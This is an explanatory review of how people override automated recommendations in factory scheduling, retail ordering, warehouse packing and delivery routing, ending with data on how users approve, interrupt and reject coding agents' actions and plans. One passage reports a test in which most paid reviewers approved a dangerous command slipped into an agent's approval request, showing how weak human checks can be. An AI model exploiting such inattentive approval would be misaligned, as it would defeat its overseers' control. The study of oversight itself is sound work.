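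Larco and colleagues put numbers on this. On average, schedulers spent 50.5% of their time requesting, using or passing on information, and 27.1% on scheduling decisions. Another 10.6% went on monitoring things such as stocks and production. The categories are not entirely clean, because the researchers' coding list puts reading e-mail under monitoring and asking for a change to an order under any of several headings. Their statistical tests also treat the 19 shifts as independent, although the same few people worked them. (The paper's abstract mentions seven schedulers, but its table lists eight.)

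A published extract from the log shows how the information feeds into decisions. At 9:35 one morning, a scheduler began comparing possible production sequences. At 9:42 the scheduler met the plant's staff and asked for more detail about capacity and stocks. At 9:51 the scheduler asked a sales representative to delay some orders, which would free capacity at the plant. At 9:58 a problem with a customer's delivery note interrupted the conversation. If the sales representative agreed to the delay, the software would compute a schedule that met the later due dates. An analyst who looked at the schedule afterwards would see the software's sequence but no sign that a person had changed the problem.

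Schedulers also try to prevent trouble. F. G. Coburn wrote around 1918 that the job called for "imaginative powers to enable him to interpret his charts and foresee trouble", and Wiers and McKay found that this description still fit. The scheduler at the circuit-board factory had more than a hundred rules of thumb for anticipating problems and taking precautions. Webster's scheduler at the cutting-tool firm spent much of their effort spotting problems early. When a precaution works, the problem doesn't occur, so these contributions are especially hard to count.

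Schedulers act on some information that would never go into a database. At one site, a scheduler fixed a job at a particular place in the schedule because of a crew's attitude during training. That information mattered only for one job on one shift. Another scheduler kept critical jobs away from a worker with an alcohol problem. Wiers and McKay point out that recording this could expose the company to legal trouble. But if it goes unrecorded, the worker cannot contest the scheduler's judgment.

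### The machine that became two

Wiers and McKay describe a scheduler's decision that went well beyond what the software allowed. The factory had a machine with two stages, normally bolted and welded together, and the software treated it as a single resource that could do one job at a time. The job scheduled at the time needed only one stage. The scheduler realised that, with a little work, staff could separate the stages and run another job on the free one.

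The software's database had no entry for half a machine. Changing the database would have taken too long, and the scheduler wanted to assign the job immediately and print the paperwork for the shop floor. The scheduler therefore needed to enter two jobs on one machine at once, which the software treated as impossible. Wiers and McKay call this "the ability to lie to the computer".

In a hypothetical example, the first job takes four hours, the second takes three, and separating the stages takes half an hour. The software would finish the second job after seven hours, while the scheduler could finish it after three and a half.

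The pilots' tasks in the German helicopter study could only narrow the planner's choices, but the scheduler's idea widened them. Let P be the schedules that the software considers valid, and Q the larger set that becomes possible once the machine is in two pieces. Since P is a subset of Q:

min cost over Q ≤ min cost over P

Ignoring the cost of taking the machine apart, the best schedule after the change is at least as good as any the software could have found without it, however long it searched. The scheduler's contribution was origination, because it relaxed a constraint that everyone had treated as fixed, but on a scheduling screen it would look like a modification that broke a rule.

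### How often schedulers changed the computed schedule

The counts are few, and they measure different things.

| Setting | What people did with the software's output |
|---|---|
| One factory in Wiers and McKay's review | Schedulers reportedly deleted the plan every morning and started again by hand |
| The job shop that McKay and Wiers followed for nine years | Modified about 30% of the daily reports, some of them only slightly |
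| Smaller British manufacturers, surveyed in 1994 | Many firms adjusted or overrode schedules frequently |
| Decision-support systems in earlier studies that Boasson cites | Departed from recommendations 30–40% of the time on average |
| One large company, by an analyst's estimate to Boasson | Departed from about 10% of recommendations |

In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008), Jan Fransoo and Vincent Wiers compared an MRP system's proposals with what planners decided. MRP, or material requirements planning, works backwards from delivery dates to calculate what a factory should make or buy, and when. Fransoo and Wiers found that planners "systematically and largely" neglected the proposals.

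The two figures of about 30% are not comparable, because one is the share of reports that schedulers changed at all and the other is an average over recommendations in systems that were not necessarily in factories. None of these figures separates changes made in the scheduling software from schedules rebuilt on paper or in a spreadsheet. If a scheduler exports the plan, rearranges it in a spreadsheet and hands out the result, the software's records could show complete acceptance.

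People may not follow the official schedule. *‘Common sense’ realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (1995) compared formal with informal practice and described a scheduler who kept several schedules. According to Wiers and McKay, one was a "political" schedule for the world to see, others were realistic or idealistic, and the scheduler gave the production line an optimistic one by word of mouth. They report seeing several schedules in use at every factory they worked with. An edit rate based on the political schedule would measure what the scheduler was willing to show managers.

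### Why they changed it

The most common explanation for what schedulers contributed is that they had information the software lacked. McKay judged that about 30% of the extra information a scheduler needed to turn a computed sequence into a workable schedule could not easily or legally go into a computer. The other 70% could in principle, though it would rarely be worth programming a rule for something that matters on only one day. Schedulers in these studies may therefore have been partly making up for incomplete data.

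The scheduler Boasson studied, whom he calls Bob, supplied missing constraints before the software computed anything. The plant's liquid products differed slightly in weight, which affected how many pallets a truck could legally or safely carry. The software left out many of the shipping limits, so Bob grouped the orders into feasible truckloads as he typed in the demand. This also spread out the production needed to fill those truckloads. Boasson could see this because Bob explained his reasoning as he worked, and a count of Bob's later changes would not have shown it.

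The objective can also be wrong for the job. In a survey by de Snoo and colleagues, cited by Larco and colleagues, 45% of respondents thought that giving quick answers to the people who rely on the schedule was more important than optimising it, rising to 55% among those in highly uncertain environments. A scheduler who accepts a slightly worse sequence to answer the sales department quickly may be doing what the company wants, even though the schedule scores worse on a cost formula.

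Schedulers make other changes because of how the software behaves. MRP systems are prone to "nervousness", in which a small change in demand causes a large change in the plan. If a factory makes a part in batches of 100 and has none in stock, raising an order from 100 parts to 101 doubles the planned production. The extra batch may take machine time that other orders need. A scheduler who expects the order to fall back to 100 tomorrow has good reason to ignore the change today.

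Schedulers also need to understand why something in the schedule has moved, especially when they reschedule often. Wiers and McKay describe a scheduler who trusted the software and a manager two levels up who did not and kept challenging its schedules. In laboratory experiments by Muir and Moray, people's trust fell after any sign of incompetence in the automation, even a fault that had no effect on the overall result. An override can therefore be a reaction to an earlier mistake more than to the current schedule.

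*Practical Production Control*, McKay and Wiers's guide for practitioners, lists as many nontechnical reasons as technical ones for the failure of scheduling tools. The nontechnical reasons include badly run installation projects.

### Interventions that make the schedule worse

Some of the changes schedulers make to the software's plans probably reflect habit or local convenience. Fransoo and Wiers chose a setting in which the system's model represented reality adequately, so missing information is a weaker explanation for the changes there. People also neglected the software's proposals more when the problem was more complex. This weakens the case for overrides, because Wiers and McKay expect software to have its greatest advantage over people when a well-defined problem has too many combinations for a person to consider. However, the study compared people's decisions with the software's,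 and a different decision is not necessarily worse.

Wiers's study of the truck manufacturer came closer to measuring harm, because it related schedulers' actions to performance. Some actions helped in the short term but hurt later, and a scheduler who saw only the immediate benefit could easily keep repeating them. The study covered four schedulers, too few to estimate how often intervention does harm. They behaved quite differently even when they controlled equivalent production units, which suggests that personal habit played a part. A good schedule did not guarantee good performance, and Wiers and McKay concede that a reliable quantitative model of this work is very difficult to build.

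Boasson also describes simulations by Powell and colleagues in which users' departures from an optimised plan could spoil it so badly that a simple short-sighted approach would do nearly as well, and sometimes better. The parts of an optimised schedule depend on one another, so a local change that looks sensible can damage the whole. For example, software may run a small order early because the next machine will need it at noon, and a scheduler who postpones that order leaves the next machine idle. The simulations cannot establish how often factory schedulers make such changes.

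Constant rescheduling may also fail to solve the problem that prompts it. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves, where on-time delivery stayed poor even though staff kept rescheduling open orders and updating lead times. The article attributes this to planning in hierarchical layers, which can make delays and backlogs worse. The case therefore only partly supports the argument against frequent changes, because the staff may not have caused the instability they were reacting to.

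People may persist with harmful changes because they rarely find out what would have happened otherwise. Davis and Kotteman found in an experiment that people followed a decision rule more often when they could compare their own results with those the rule would have produced. A factory could make the same comparison by keeping the software's original schedule and simulating it with the breakdowns and late deliveries that occurred. The simulation would need to include whatever the scheduler knew, or it would wrongly show the split machine as a mistake.

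### How far a few factories can take the argument

The split machine case proves that a scheduler can find a schedule outside the set the software could produce. One well-documented case is enough to establish that this kind of contribution exists, but not how often it occurs.

McKay's sites were among the hardest for software. Wiers later classified factories by how much uncertainty they face and how much people on the shop floor can do to recover from problems, and McKay had studied the type that is high on both. At such a site, McKay found that about 10% of scheduling decisions were exceptions. Mostly routine events, such as machine failures, caused them, but the solution differed almost every time. A stable plant could have far fewer exceptions, and its schedulers might have much less to add.

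Bob's plant was also unusual because it performed markedly better than the company's other plants on every measure. Bob may be part of the reason, but Boasson did not observe schedulers at the weaker plants, who may have overridden their software just as often. Boasson reports that Bob normally talked himself through his decisions, partly to prepare for a committee that reviewed the schedule, but a researcher's presence could still have made him more careful to have reasons for them.

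Wiers and McKay say the research is too limited to support general quantitative conclusions. Studies of shops, warehouses and delivery firms cover many more overrides, but usually give less detail about the reasons for them.

### Software that leaves room for the scheduler

The best example of software built around a scheduler's work comes from the plant that McKay and Wiers followed for nine years. The software used the scheduler's own vocabulary, including four ways of expressing the load on a machine. Its menus followed the working day, with particular functions for 6:00, 6:30, 7:00 and 8:00 in the morning and others that appeared on Fridays. The scheduler could control a single assignment in detail or have the software make many decisions at once, and could edit the result in either case.

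It also accepted assignments that its database ruled out. NASA's SPIFe similarly let operators break rules while they worked on a plan, but SPIFe listed the violations. For the manager who distrusted the schedules, McKay and Wiers added reports that could expand to show the information behind a decision. Schedulers used the job-shop version routinely while still changing about 30% of its reports. There was no similar plant using standard software for comparison, so nobody can say how much the design improved production.

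Wiers and van der Schaaf argue in *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks* that the division of work should depend on the type of production unit, so giving the scheduler more control is not always the right design. In a stable plant, software can set exact times. Where machine operators can deal with small disturbances themselves, Wiers and McKay suggest a schedule that recommends a sequence and limits how much earlier or later each job can move. The operators then choose the final order of work within the limits the scheduler sets.

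In one recent design for AI scheduling, an optimisation engine checks in the background which orders a worker could start, given the state of the machine and materials, the worker's qualifications and the safety rules. The worker then chooses freely from those orders. Another recent design asks employees about their availability a little at a time and accounts for the annoyance of repeated questions, because annoyed people may give worse answers.

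A list of feasible orders could spare workers many wasted attempts, and it includes details that ordinary company software leaves out. But workers can choose only from the list, so how the engine determines feasibility matters more than how it ranks the orders. At the factory with the two-stage machine, the engine would have marked the machine as busy and left the second job off the list. A trial of such a system should record the orders that workers wanted but could not find.

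## Override and approval records from systems in daily use

Observers in a factory can follow only a few schedulers at a time, but shops, warehouses and delivery firms keep logs of thousands or even millions of decisions, usually because their software stores its recommendations anyway. When an operator departs from a recommendation, the log normally records an override.

### What a log keeps and loses

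A useful log records what the software recommended, what the person did, and what happened afterwards. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) provides such a log from a logistics company that operates in two countries. It gives the planned and actual order of stops on each route, along with the driver's identity, arrival information, time windows and distances. A researcher can see that a driver changed the planned order, but not why. The distances are straight lines, so the data would not show that a river separates two stops.

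Like the records of planning sessions, these logs leave out ideas that people considered and dropped, and they rarely show who set the constraints.

The results are also hard to interpret because people choose which recommendations to change. Suppose store managers mostly change orders before public holidays, when demand is difficult to predict. Those orders will probably lead to more empty shelves than ordinary ones, even if every change helped. Simply comparing changed orders with unchanged ones would then make the managers' changes look harmful.

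### Store managers and automated orders

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) covers 19,417 item-store combinations from five stores in a supermarket chain where software advised managers what to order. Managers consistently changed the advice by bringing orders forward. Van Donselaar and colleagues suggest that managers may make such changes because they think the system is suboptimal, or because their incentives differ from its objective of minimising cost.

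An example with invented numbers shows how a change can worsen the software's score and still help the store. The software schedules 20 cases for delivery on Thursday and 80 on Friday. Keeping a case for an extra day costs €0.20. Staff can shelve 50 cases a day in normal hours, and each additional case costs €2 in overtime. The manager moves 30 cases from Friday to Thursday, so that 50 arrive each day.

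change in storage cost = 30 × €0.20 = +€6

change in overtime = −30 × €2 = −€60

If the software's formula counts only storage costs, an analyst relying on it would see the manager's change as a €6 loss, although it left the store €54 better off. But the log would look the same if Friday's overtime cost nothing extra and the manager just preferred a quiet Friday, so a lower score alone doesn't show whether a change helped or hurt the store.

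*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers managers ordering less than the software proposes. The data come from perishable products at an upmarket European chain, where managers changed 2,418 of 11,343 proposals (21.3%).

| | No stockout in the previous week | Stockout in the previous week |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 9,361 | 1,982 |
| Accepted unchanged | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Manager ordered less | 14.6% | 20.7% |
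| Manager ordered more | 6.1% | 3.5% |

The researchers attribute the decision to order less of something that has just run out to censorship bias, in which people mistake sales for demand. If a shop has 30 trays of strawberries and sells the last one at two o'clock, the manager sees 30 sales. The software might estimate from the morning's pace that customers wanted 45, and propose 45 for the next day. A manager who thinks demand was 30 will cut the proposed order, and the strawberries may run out again.

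The researchers used a statistical model to account for the fact that managers chose which proposals to change. They found that cutting a proposed order after a stockout raised the risk of another stockout. Anchoring on the size of past orders predicted cuts better than censorship bias did, but the cuts explained by censorship bias did more to cause stockouts. Some managers will still have had good reasons for their cuts, such as knowing that a one-day festival had emptied the shelf.

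The 21.3% covers only occasions when the software proposed an order. It excludes any order a manager placed without a proposal, although such orders are the closest thing to origination in this setting.

### Merchants with the right to override

An experiment can avoid the problem of people choosing which cases to change. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran one at a car spare-parts retailer, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. Most firms let managers override data-driven tools in case they know something the tool doesn't. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested how this right affects profits and found that it reduced them.

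This is better evidence of harm than a log alone could provide, but it covers only the combined effect of all overrides. If six overrides lose €100 each and four gain €100 each, removing the right to override saves €200 but also prevents the four good decisions. A firm would do better to identify those four and keep them.

Other firms have had different results. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites work by Phillips and colleagues in which local salespeople raised profits by adjusting a central price list for car loans. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) review many such studies and conclude that departing from recommendations generally worsens performance. One exception in their review is Kawaguchi's field experiment, in which vending-machine workers often ignored advice about which products to stock, with no loss of performance.

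### Packers who take a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of workers' deviations from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't follow the instruction exactly, or doesn't want to. For example, the items may fit the recommended box only if the worker arranges them like a puzzle. In both cases the log might show only that the worker took a larger box.

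The distinction is also useful outside warehouses, because only information deviations add knowledge to the plan. Complexity deviations can still be reasonable. The algorithm was designed to focus on using the box's volume efficiently, but a packing solution that takes a minute to work out may be worse than using a slightly larger box.

### Drivers who leave the planned route

Drivers depart from their instructions much more often than packers do. Li and Phillips studied a large soft-drink company's routes in Mexico and the United States and found that 75% of deliveries did not follow the planned order, according to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul. Drivers were more likely to deviate, and to add distance, on routes with more customers.

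Rates this high can partly reflect how deviations are counted. Suppose the plan is to visit A, B, C, D and E, and the driver makes one decision to change it, going to E first and then following the plan. All five stops are now in a different position in the sequence, which gives a deviation rate of 100%. But three of the four planned journeys between stops are unchanged, so the rate is 25% if journeys are counted instead.

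Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul used a larger dataset of 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they computed the fastest routes themselves and compared them with the routes the couriers took. The couriers never saw the computed routes, so the results describe how people choose routes but can't be used to calculate an override rate.

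The couriers' routes took 91% longer than the computed ones on average, with a median of 54%, based on the researchers' predicted travel times. Couriers strongly preferred the nearest stop, even if this made the rest of the route slower. The preference was stronger in rush hour and when many packages remained. Actual travel times were also well above the predicted ones, which the researchers take as a sign that couriers had no better information about traffic than the model used.

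The couriers may have known more about the customers. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul mention that drivers can visit offices and shops when someone is likely to be there, and that about 10–15% of packages need another delivery. A slower route that finds more people in could avoid some second trips, but the computed route minimised only travel time. This could justify some of the extra time, though probably not a near doubling. Inexperienced couriers lost more time when they deviated, which fits the idea that useful local knowledge takes time to acquire.

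### Approving an action and approving a plan

Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, may require the user to approve a single action, such as deleting a file, or a plan for the whole job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of approval in the company's own coding agent.

Two other sources describe what people do while the agent works and after it replies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code and from other firms' products that run on Anthropic's models. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user.

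| What the user responds to | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A request to carry out one action | 97% approved, 3% rejected | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| A proposed plan | 39% rejected | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Work in progress | Interrupted in about 5% of turns by newer users and 9% by experienced ones | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Work in progress | Interrupted in 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
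| The agent's reply | Corrected, rejected or reported as a failure about 46% of the time | Baumann and colleagues |

The 97% approval rate for actions, by itself, overstates how passive users were. People can approve every command and still object to the result, because deciding whether to allow a test run doesn't involve judging whether the agent is solving the right problem. Reviewing a plan does involve that judgment, and users rejected plans thirteen times as often as actions.

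Approval of single actions is also weak evidence that anyone checked them. In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one approval request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check by default. Later logs will therefore contain fewer human approvals, whether or not people have become less attentive.

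The rejection rate for plans also needs careful reading, because a user can reject several drafts before accepting one. If every job eventually ended with an accepted plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two rejections for every three accepted plans. A user who rejects two drafts and accepts the third has a rejection rate of 67% but may be satisfied with the final plan. Anthropic does not report what users objected to or whether the next draft included their ideas. People who have an agent plan first may also care more about the plan than other users would.

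### How experience changes oversight

Anthropic's February report found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as people changing their method, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the most experienced users also used the system unusually often. The data on automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the report's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Those users may have differed from the rest at the start, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may also take on harder tasks.

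Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user wanted to change the requirements. When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). An interruption can introduce something the agent had not considered, rather than just select one of its proposals.

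Anthropic also reports that its agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 4.5%. Their volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, so the results may not apply to everyone else. Language models classified much of the behaviour in both studies, including the 46% of replies users pushed back against.

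Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who shaped the plan. It covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

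The 70% human share is large, but it doesn't measure how often users came up with an approach themselves, because Anthropic's two categories don't separate those users from users who picked an approach the agent offered.

The report also shows why the number of messages people send is a poor measure of their influence. The agent took about twelve actions for each message from an expert and about five for each message from a novice. An accountant who explains exactly which reconciliation rules a program must follow can determine most of what it does in one message, but would look less involved than a novice who sends ten vague corrections.

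### The missing count of plan edits

None of these usage reports shows how often people edit a proposed plan, and no other public record appears to. The edit rates from laboratory studies of model-made plans therefore can't be compared with rates from daily use.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of OpenAI's Codex, which people use for research, documents and data analysis as well as coding. It measured how intensively people used Codex by output, task complexity, reusable instructions, running time and the number of agents working at once. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Those users presumably have less time to study each plan, but the measures can't show whether they change plans less often.

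Public software projects don't supply the missing records. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 projects and found only 85 saved plan files, in ten of them. One project supplied 77.6% of the files. Most files appeared in only one commit (a saved set of changes), so readers can't tell whether anyone edited the plan before saving it.

The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected may be more useful, because they include the full conversations. Researchers could look for proposed plans in them, compare each draft with the next and trace the changes to what the user wrote. So far, Baumann and colleagues have measured what happened to the code that agents wrote. About 59% of it ended up in the users' saved changes, and the rest was lost mainly because people decided not to keep it. That gives an idea of how much people reject, but either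 the user or the agent could have written the replacement.

### Changing the recommendation, the permission or the review

Sun and colleagues reduced overrides at Alibaba by predicting them. Their new algorithm identified packages that workers were likely to move to a larger box and recommended a larger box for them. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) adds that the savings from shorter delays exceed any extra material cost of larger boxes.

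The override rate fell because the algorithm now used workers' past choices to make its recommendations. Workers had more influence on the plan even though the log showed fewer overrides, so an analyst who saw only the lower rate might wrongly conclude that they had become more obedient. Similarly, workers in Kawaguchi's vending-machine experiment followed the advice more when the algorithm took their beliefs into account. An algorithm trained on overrides also risks learning bad habits, such as drivers' preference for the nearest stop.

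The supermarket researchers took the opposite approach and simulated blocking every cut that managers made after a recent stockout. They found that this would reduce stockouts with little extra inventory cost. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only the date of the last stockout, but it would also block the manager who knows about the festival. The simulation also can't show how managers would react. Some might enter a false stock figure to get a smaller proposal, much as a factory scheduler entered two jobs on one machine. Asking managers for a reason before accepting a cut would be less restrictive, and it would record their reasons, which ordinary logs lack.

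*Waypoint* (2026) tested a more demanding way to review coding agents' plans. In a user study, sixteen people used both an agent's ordinary plan mode and the Waypoint interface, which let them comment on a plan and edit its text and checklists. Because researchers assigned the review task, participants may have acted differently than they would on a busy working day.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
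|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Versions of the plan | 37 | 39 |

The number of versions was almost the same, so the extra time did not come from more rounds of revision. The time includes the agent's revisions and the participants' reading and editing. Ten extra minutes matters little if the agent is about to work for several hours, but is hard to justify for a job that takes it two minutes.
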